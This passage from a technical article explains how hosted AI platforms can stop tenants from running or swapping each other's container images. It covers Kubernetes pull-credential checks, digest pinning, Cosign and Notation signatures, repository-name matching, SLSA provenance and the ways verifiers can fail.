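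3. When another workload requests the image, the kubelet compares that workload's credential with the record. If the hash or the secret matches, the container starts from the local copy without contacting the registry.
4. If neither matches, the kubelet tries to pull the image with the new credential. If the registry refuses, the container does not start.

In the example, customer 418's credential would not match the record, and the registry would block 418 from pulling 417's image. Customer 417 could still restart their own app during a registry outage.

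Kubernetes introduced the check as a test feature in version 1.33. According to the Kubernetes list of features, the check moved to beta in version 1.35, has been on by default since then, and is still in beta as of version 1.37. Version 1.38 is due on December 16, 2026, and Linuxiac's *Kubernetes 1.38 Set to Improve Resource Management and Pod Evictions* (2026) does not include the check among the main changes.

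Operators can choose how strict the check is. The default setting exempts images that the kubelet didn't put on the node. A stricter one exempts only images on a list, and the strictest exempts none. Operators can also turn the check off. A platform that loads large base images onto its nodes in advance could put them on the list and have the kubelet check everything else.

An upgrade can leave private images available to other tenants. When the check is first turned on, the kubelet has no records, so it treats every image already on the node as preloaded. Under the default setting, any tenant on that node can use those images. The Kubernetes documentation advises removing private images from the node before turning on the check. An operator who deletes the kubelet's records while fixing another problem could expose the images on the node again after the kubelet's next restart.

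The check also does not detect expired credentials. Kubernetes treats a credential that once pulled an image as permanently valid for the local copy, and recommends contacting the registry every time a container starts if that is a concern. If a company ends a contractor's access to a private image, the contractor may still be able to run the image on a node that already has a copy.

The documents differ on what happens when an operator replaces the credential in an existing secret. Kubernetes (2025) describes a matching secret as sufficient to reuse the cached image, while the main documentation says that a replaced credential triggers a new pull. An operator who needs to cut off access should therefore delete the image from the nodes or force a registry check, instead of relying on a new credential.

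The most important gap for hosted AI platforms is that the check can only separate tenants who have different credentials. If a node uses its own identity to pull everyone's images, the kubelet records those images as available to every workload on the node, so tenant 418 can still start tenant 417's image. Contacting the registry at every start would not help, because the registry would receive the same node identity each time. The provider has to give each tenant's workloads their own pull credential, or make sure its own software never lets a customer name another tenant's image.

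## Signing images and checking them before they run

Narrow credentials and separate repositories make it harder for an attacker to replace an image. If an attacker replaces one anyway, the platform can check the image against a record that a stolen push credential can't alter, and refuse to run it if the two don't match.

### Deploying by digest

The simplest record is a digest written into the deployment configuration. In the earlier example, naming digest A there would have kept new nodes from running B after the attacker moved the tag "v1".

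The protection then depends on who chooses the digest. If a deployment service pins each new version by looking up its tag in the registry just after the upload, an attacker who moves the tag before the lookup gets their own image pinned. The service should instead take the digest from the trusted publishing program, which calculated it before the upload. The platform also has to protect its database of chosen digests, since anyone who can edit it can select a different image.

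Pinning blocks welcome changes too. If a customer pins a base image by digest, their app misses security fixes until somebody updates the digest.

### Registries that refuse to move a tag

Some registries can make tags immutable, so that they refuse a push that would point an existing tag at a different image. This protects people who pull by tag without requiring them to change anything. In the KICS attack, it would have protected the five tags the attacker moved, but it would not have stopped the attacker from creating two new tags that looked like the next release. A platform that always deploys the newest tag would have run the false version.

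Immutable tags suit a platform that gives every build its own number, but not one that relies on "latest". An attacker who can turn the setting off can move tags again, so a push credential should not include permission to change it. An operator should also test whether someone with permission to delete a tag can recreate it for a different image.

### How signing works

A digest identifies an image's content but not who made it. A signature links the digest to a signer. Two open-source tools for this are Cosign, from the Sigstore project, and Notation, from the Notary Project. With Cosign, the process works like this:

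1. The builder finishes the image and hashes its manifest to get the digest, *D*.
2. Cosign writes *D* into a short document called the payload.
3. The signer signs a hash of the payload with a private key.
4. Cosign stores the payload and the signature in a registry.
5. Before a container starts, an admission check fetches the signature, verifies who made it, and compares the digest in the payload with the digest of the image.

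Sigstore's *Cosign Signature Specifications* describes the link between signature and image as two hashes, one inside the other:

signature = Sign(H(payload)), where the payload contains *D* = H(manifest).

Sigstore's *Cosign Image Signatures* points out that without the comparison in step 5, the verifier has shown only that somebody signed an object in the registry, and that object may have nothing to do with the image.

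The signer can use a long-lived private key, but a thief who copies that key can sign images until the platform stops trusting it. Sigstore also offers a method with no long-lived key, which *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as that of an automated build workflow, and a service called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate for it. The signer then signs the image, and a log called Rekor records the signature. A verifier can accept the signature long after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

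A large AI platform may prefer to run its own copies of these services. If it makes 500,000 images a day and records them all in a public log, outsiders could learn a lot about its customers' activity.

Notation signs a descriptor, a short record of an image's type, size and digest. According to Debian's copy of *notation.go*, part of the project's code, signers can use local or remote keys and add their own labels to the signed data.

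### Where the signature goes

Cosign used to store each signature under a tag made from the image's digest. Kubernetes' official images have signatures of this kind (Kubernetes, 2026). Attestations, which are signed statements about an image, get a similar tag. According to Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format*, this tag points to a single manifest that holds all the image's attestations, so adding another one changes the manifest's digest. A registry that makes every tag immutable would therefore refuse the second attestation.

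Since version 3, Cosign has by default used a newer registry feature called referrers, in which the signature's manifest identifies the image it belongs to. Sigstore's *OCI and Referrers* says that registries without this feature still need the older format. Sigstore plans to start removing the older functions for version 4, according to its *Cosign v3 is now available*, so platforms may have to upgrade older registries first.

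### The check before a container starts

Kyverno, an open-source tool that enforces rules in Kubernetes clusters, can reject an image if a required signature is missing or comes from the wrong signer. By default, it also replaces the tag in the workload's configuration with the image's digest.

Without that replacement, an attacker could leave the tag on the genuine image during the check, then move it to another image before the node pulls it. The Linux company SUSE warns about this gap in its guide to writing policies for Kubewarden, a similar tool. Kubewarden's verification function returns the digest of the image it checked, and the policy's author has to make sure the container starts from that digest.

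### Provenance attestations and SLSA levels

Unlike a signature alone, a provenance attestation records how an image was made, including who built it, from which source and by what process. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) outlines the common format for attestations, which comes from the in-toto project. Each statement has one or more subjects, a type, and a predicate containing the details. For a customer's app, the subject would be the image's digest, and the predicate could give the builder, the customer's number and a hash of the uploaded files.

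SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that uses this format for build provenance and grades how hard the provenance is to forge. Its current build levels, simplified, are:

| Level | What the builder must do | What a malicious customer might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance | Edit or forge it |
| 2 | Run as a hosted service that signs the provenance | Forge it from inside a build that can reach the signing key |
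| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from customers' build instructions | Have malicious code built and accurately recorded |

Some descriptions still include a fourth level from an earlier version. AI platforms should aim for Level 3, because their builders run strangers' commands. At Hugging Face, customers' build instructions could reach the internal registry. If they could reach a signing key in a similar way, a customer could sign false provenance.

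Verifying provenance also requires knowing what it should contain. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of software package registries, lists three ways SLSA suggests to establish this: trusting the first release and watching for changes, asking the producer, or recording the expectation with the source code. A hosting platform can use its own record of which customer requested each build. Docker's staff did this kind of check by hand when they noticed that the false KICS images came from an unfamiliar source repository.

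### When one builder signs for every tenant

Suppose a platform signs every tenant's image with one builder identity, and its clusters run any image with that signature. An attacker with a stolen push credential can't forge the signature, but can still get a genuine one because the platform signs whatever its customers upload.

The attacker signs up as customer 417 and submits an app that sends its users' data to an outside server. The builder makes an image with digest A and signs it. The attacker then uses a stolen push credential to copy the image and its signature into customer 418's repository and point 418's tag "v1" at digest A. When a new node next starts 418's app, the admission check finds a valid builder signature on digest A, so the node runs the attacker's code with access to 418's secrets and users.

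The signature remains valid in 418's repository because it covers the image, not where the image is stored. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* makes the same point about Sigstore, where an image uploaded to two registries can have identical signatures in both. Deploying by digest would have prevented this swap, provided the platform got the digest from the publisher. Checking for SLSA Level 3 would not have helped, because the same trusted builder also made the attacker's image.

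The platform can close the gap by having the builder include the repository name in the signed data, and having the verifier compare that name with the one the workload requests. The complete check is:

signer = builder
signed digest = digest of the image
signed repository = requested repository

Digest A passes the first two comparisons but fails the third, because its signature contains the name `tenants/417/app` and the workload requested `tenants/418/app`. The attacker can't change the name without invalidating the signature.

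### Rules for matching names

Podman and other container tools can make this comparison with a policy file. The manual page *containers-policy.json(5)* (Trmač, 2016), which now also covers Sigstore, lists six rules for matching names. The table applies them to the swap and to a second attack, in which somebody tags customer 418's own "v1" image as "v2".

| Rule | What the signed name must match | 417's image under 418's tag | 418's "v1" image under "v2" |
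|---|---|---|---|
| matchExact | The requested repository and tag | Rejected | Rejected |
| matchRepoDigestOrExact (default) | The requested repository and tag, or only the repository if the request uses a digest | Rejected | Rejected if requested by tag |
| matchRepository | The requested repository | Rejected | Accepted |
| exactReference | A full name written in the policy | Rejected if the policy names 418's image | Depends on the tag in the policy |
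| exactRepository | A repository written in the policy | Rejected if the policy names 418's repository | Accepted |
| remapIdentity | The requested name after the tool replaces its prefix, then as in the default | Rejected | Rejected if requested by tag |

The first three rules compare the signature with whatever name the workload requests, so a platform with 50,000 tenants can protect them all with one rule. The exact rules and remapIdentity are mainly for mirrors, where the local name differs from the name the original publisher signed.

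If Kyverno has already replaced a tag with a digest, a node using the default rule compares only the repository. The swap between tenants still fails, but the node no longer checks which version of the image it is running.

OKD, the community version of Red Hat's OpenShift, offers name matching in its own image policies. Its documentation includes the same default-style rule, which requires the signed name to be in the right repository.

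### What Cosign checks by default

To verify an image signed without a long-lived key, a Cosign user has to state which identity and login service to accept. Cosign then checks by default that the digest in the payload matches the image, according to Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures*. If all tenants share one builder identity, both checks pass even when customer 417's image is in customer 418's repository.

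The payload has a field for the image's name, but the field "is ignored", according to the Sigstore specification packaged with Cosign 2.5. Cosign borrowed its payload from an older format, described in Arch Linux's *container-signature(5)* manual, in which the name and the digest are both in the critical part of the signature, where a verifier must reject unexpected data.

A comment in Sigstore's *payload.go* (2021) says that almost all software using these signatures must verify that the claimed name fits what the user requested. Cosign's basic verification command doesn't do this, so someone who assumes it does will miss the swap.

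The newer signature format doesn't always tie a signature to an image's name. Sigstore's experimental Rust library requires the signed statement to contain a digest but lets it omit the name, because some statements made by Cosign have none (Sigstore, 2026). The library also leaves inspecting the predicate to its users, so recording a customer's number there offers no protection unless the platform's policy checks it.

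Operators who use the policy file may find that it rejects legitimate images. When a workload requests an image by tag, the default policy requires the signed name to match both the repository and the tag, but Cosign signatures usually name only the repository. The operator then has to choose matchRepository or exactRepository, and Trmač warns that neither protects against somebody moving a signed image to an unexpected tag. Signing the full name may be a better solution, and Sigstore's *cosign sign* lists an option that lets the signer set it.

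### Other ways to tie a signature to a tenant

If a platform's verifier can't match repository names, the builder can add a label such as "tenant = 418" to the signature. When a user tells Cosign to check for a label, verification fails unless the signature has that label with the same value. The signature on customer 417's image would have the label "tenant = 417", so the image would fail a check for "tenant = 418".

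Both values have to come from the platform's own records, as with the publishing program's choice of repository. The admission check should look up the workload's owner there too, because an attacker may be able to edit the workload's description.

A provider could also give each tenant a separate signing identity. An identity can be as specific as one build workflow and branch, which users must name under the instructions that Chainguard, a seller of container images, gives for verifying attestations on its public images. A platform with 50,000 tenants, though, would need 50,000 identities and a way to select the right one for each workload. Matching the repository name takes less work and blocks the same swap.

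### Old images with valid signatures

An attacker can also bring back an old image from the same tenant. Suppose customer 418's version 3 fixes a flaw that let strangers read its users' files. An attacker with push rights points "latest" back at version 2. Version 2's signature is genuine and contains the right repository name, and the provenance correctly lists 418 as the submitter of the code. If the builder signed both versions as "latest", version 2 also passes a check that requires the exact name to match.

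The best protection is to deploy by a digest from the platform's record of current versions. If a platform has to deploy by tag, it can give every version its own immutable tag and sign the full name.

Some platforms may also want signatures to expire. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) describes a prototype that lets a deployment site check who signed an image and how fresh it is before running it. The researchers connected the prototype to two widely used build services, GitHub Actions and GitLab Runners, and demonstrated the admission check with tools such as Kyverno.

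A simple age limit would also reject good images that nobody has needed to update. To avoid this, the platform would have to keep re-signing the current version of each app and let signatures on older versions expire. If signatures lasted seven days, a platform with 50,000 tenants would have to make one about every 12 seconds, a light load. An attacker could then bring back only versions that had been current within the past week. But if the signing service stopped for more than a week, no app could start on a new node.

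### Removing signatures to block deployment

A strict signature check gives an attacker a way to cause an outage. If somebody deletes an image's signature, containers already running from that image continue, but the cluster won't start new ones. Under Cosign's older storage scheme, an attacker with push rights may not even need permission to delete, because they could overwrite the tag that points to the signature.

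Cosign's specification allows signatures to be stored in a different repository from the image. A platform can therefore put them where the builder's ordinary push credential doesn't work, and keep a backup elsewhere. Restoring a signature is quick because it's a small file, and the image doesn't need to change.

Separate storage doesn't prevent every outage of this kind. An attacker could still point each tag at an unsigned image, which the cluster would also reject. Deploying by digest avoids that, as long as the genuine image remains in the registry. An outage is much better for customers than running the attacker's code, so the platform shouldn't respond by making the signature optional.

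### A compromised builder or signer

An attacker who controls the signer can sign any image under any tenant's name, and the image will pass the name checks. If the attacker can change only what goes into the build, as Wiz concluded it could at IBM, the builder will sign the resulting image.

Keeping the signing key away from customers' build instructions makes the first attack harder. A policy can also require a second signature. Trmač gives an example of a policy that accepts an image only if both its vendor and a local reviewer have signed it. SUSE's *Verification configuration format* lets a policy require signatures from everyone on a list or from a minimum number of them.

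A second signer helps only if it checks something independently. If a program automatically adds a second signature to everything the builder makes, an attacker still only needs to compromise the builder. People can review a few dozen platform images, but not 500,000 tenant images a day. Customers who build images on their own computers, as Replicate's can, could in principle provide a second signature.

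A signature log makes misuse easier to find afterwards. If the builder's records show 5,000 builds and the log shows 5,001 signatures, somebody should investigate the extra one. This only works if the platform rejects signatures that aren't in the log. The container policy file can enforce that by requiring a signed receipt from Rekor.

If someone steals a signing key, the platform has to stop trusting that key, which could block every image signed with it. Reliable timestamps would let the platform keep accepting signatures from before the theft, if it knows when the theft happened. Otherwise, it has to check the images against its build records and sign them again.

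*Kettle* (2026) proposes using hardware to produce evidence of how a build ran. The provider records the source, dependencies, tools and environment, and binds this record to the finished software. Verification fails if any of them differs from the record. This could expose a builder that lies about its inputs, but a harmful package would pass if the builder recorded it accurately, so the platform would still have to decide which packages to allow.

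### When the verifier fails

Kubernetes lets an operator choose whether the cluster refuses a workload or lets it start unchecked when an outside admission service doesn't respond. The second choice keeps apps available during an outage, but it gives attackers a reason to overload the service.

A platform that runs untrusted code should refuse a workload if it can't complete the signature check. To limit outages, it can run several copies of the verifier and avoid relying on outside services during the check. A Cosign signature can include a signed statement from the transparency log that the signature was recorded. The verifier can check this statement with the log's public key, without contacting the log. It still has to fetch the signature, so if the signature is stored in a registry, a registry failure can block new containers.

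The verifier may also run as a container in the cluster. If every container needs the verifier's approval to start, the cluster can't start the verifier after a restart. Operators usually have to exempt the verifier's images from this check. They should pin those images by digest and strictly limit who can change the exemption.

If the policy file on a node has an unrecognized or duplicated field, the tool rejects the whole file and usually the operation too. An operator can still write a valid file that accepts everything. When several rules cover an image, the tool applies only the most specific one, so an exception for one repository overrides a strict rule for the whole registry. Trmač recommends rejecting images by default and then allowing particular sources.

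A verifier can also have bugs. In 2026, Sigstore fixed a bug in how Cosign checked files that used an older signature bundle format. According to Docker's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98*, if Cosign couldn't read the signer's certificate, it treated the data as a plain public key and skipped the identity checks. An attacker could therefore supply their own key. The flaw affected the commands for verifying files, not the main command for images. Sigstore also released the fix for version 2.6 and urged users to move to the newer format.

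### Administrators who can switch the check off

A cluster administrator can normally delete an admission rule, exempt a namespace from it or add a signer. An attacker with the administrator rights that Wiz gained at SAP could therefore run unsigned images.

Repeating the check on each node adds some protection, but a cluster administrator can often start a container with enough privilege to edit the node's files. By default, tools such as Podman look for a policy file in the home directory of the account that runs the containers, and use the system-wide file only if they don't find one there. Anyone who can write to that directory could therefore override a strict system-wide policy with one that accepts any image.

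No setting inside the cluster can fully restrain someone who controls it. The platform should keep administrator accounts few and temporary. It should also monitor the policy for edits, using a separate system that those accounts can't change. That system can also collect the digests of running containers and compare them with the builder's signed records. An attacker who controls the nodes could report false digests, but would have to do so consistently.

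An attacker with full control of a cluster has little need to poison the images it runs. Signature checks are still useful for the platform's other clusters. If each cluster has its own administrators and policy, an attacker who takes over one and steals a push credential can't make the others run an unsigned image.

### How often organizations sign and check images

Red Hat (2025), which sells Kubernetes software, reported in December that about half of the organizations it surveyed had adopted image signing and verification. About three-quarters used identity and access management tools, and 56% rated their approach to security as proactive.

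The figure for signing probably overstates protection. Respondents reported on their own organizations, and the figure combines signing with verification. A company could reasonably answer yes if it signs its images but only logs a warning about unsigned ones, or if it accepts any tenant's image that has the builder's signature.

Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared direct measurements of signing on Docker Hub, Hugging Face and two registries for programming packages. For Docker Hub, they counted signatures made with Docker Content Trust, an older system built into Docker's own tools. This count misses images that publishers signed with Cosign, which was not yet well integrated with Docker Hub. It also doesn't measure how many people checked a signature before running the image.

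Even a complete count of signed repositories would be a poor guide to how many downloads were of signed images. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) found that 113 of 12.7 million Docker Hub repositories accounted for 60.6% of all pulls. If only the images in those 113 repositories were signed, the share of signed repositories would be close to zero, yet most pulls would be of signed images.

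*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 practitioners about Sigstore. Interviews can help explain why organizations adopt signing, but not how many do.

Sigstore's announcement of Cosign 3 lists several large services that adopted its signed attestations, including the Python package registry PyPI in November 2024 and the Java registry Maven Central in January 2025. NVIDIA began using Sigstore to sign AI models in its NGC catalog in July 2025. But a signed model doesn't protect a customer whose platform never checks the signature. A hosted platform that builds its customers' images can sign them and check the signatures without asking customers to do anything.
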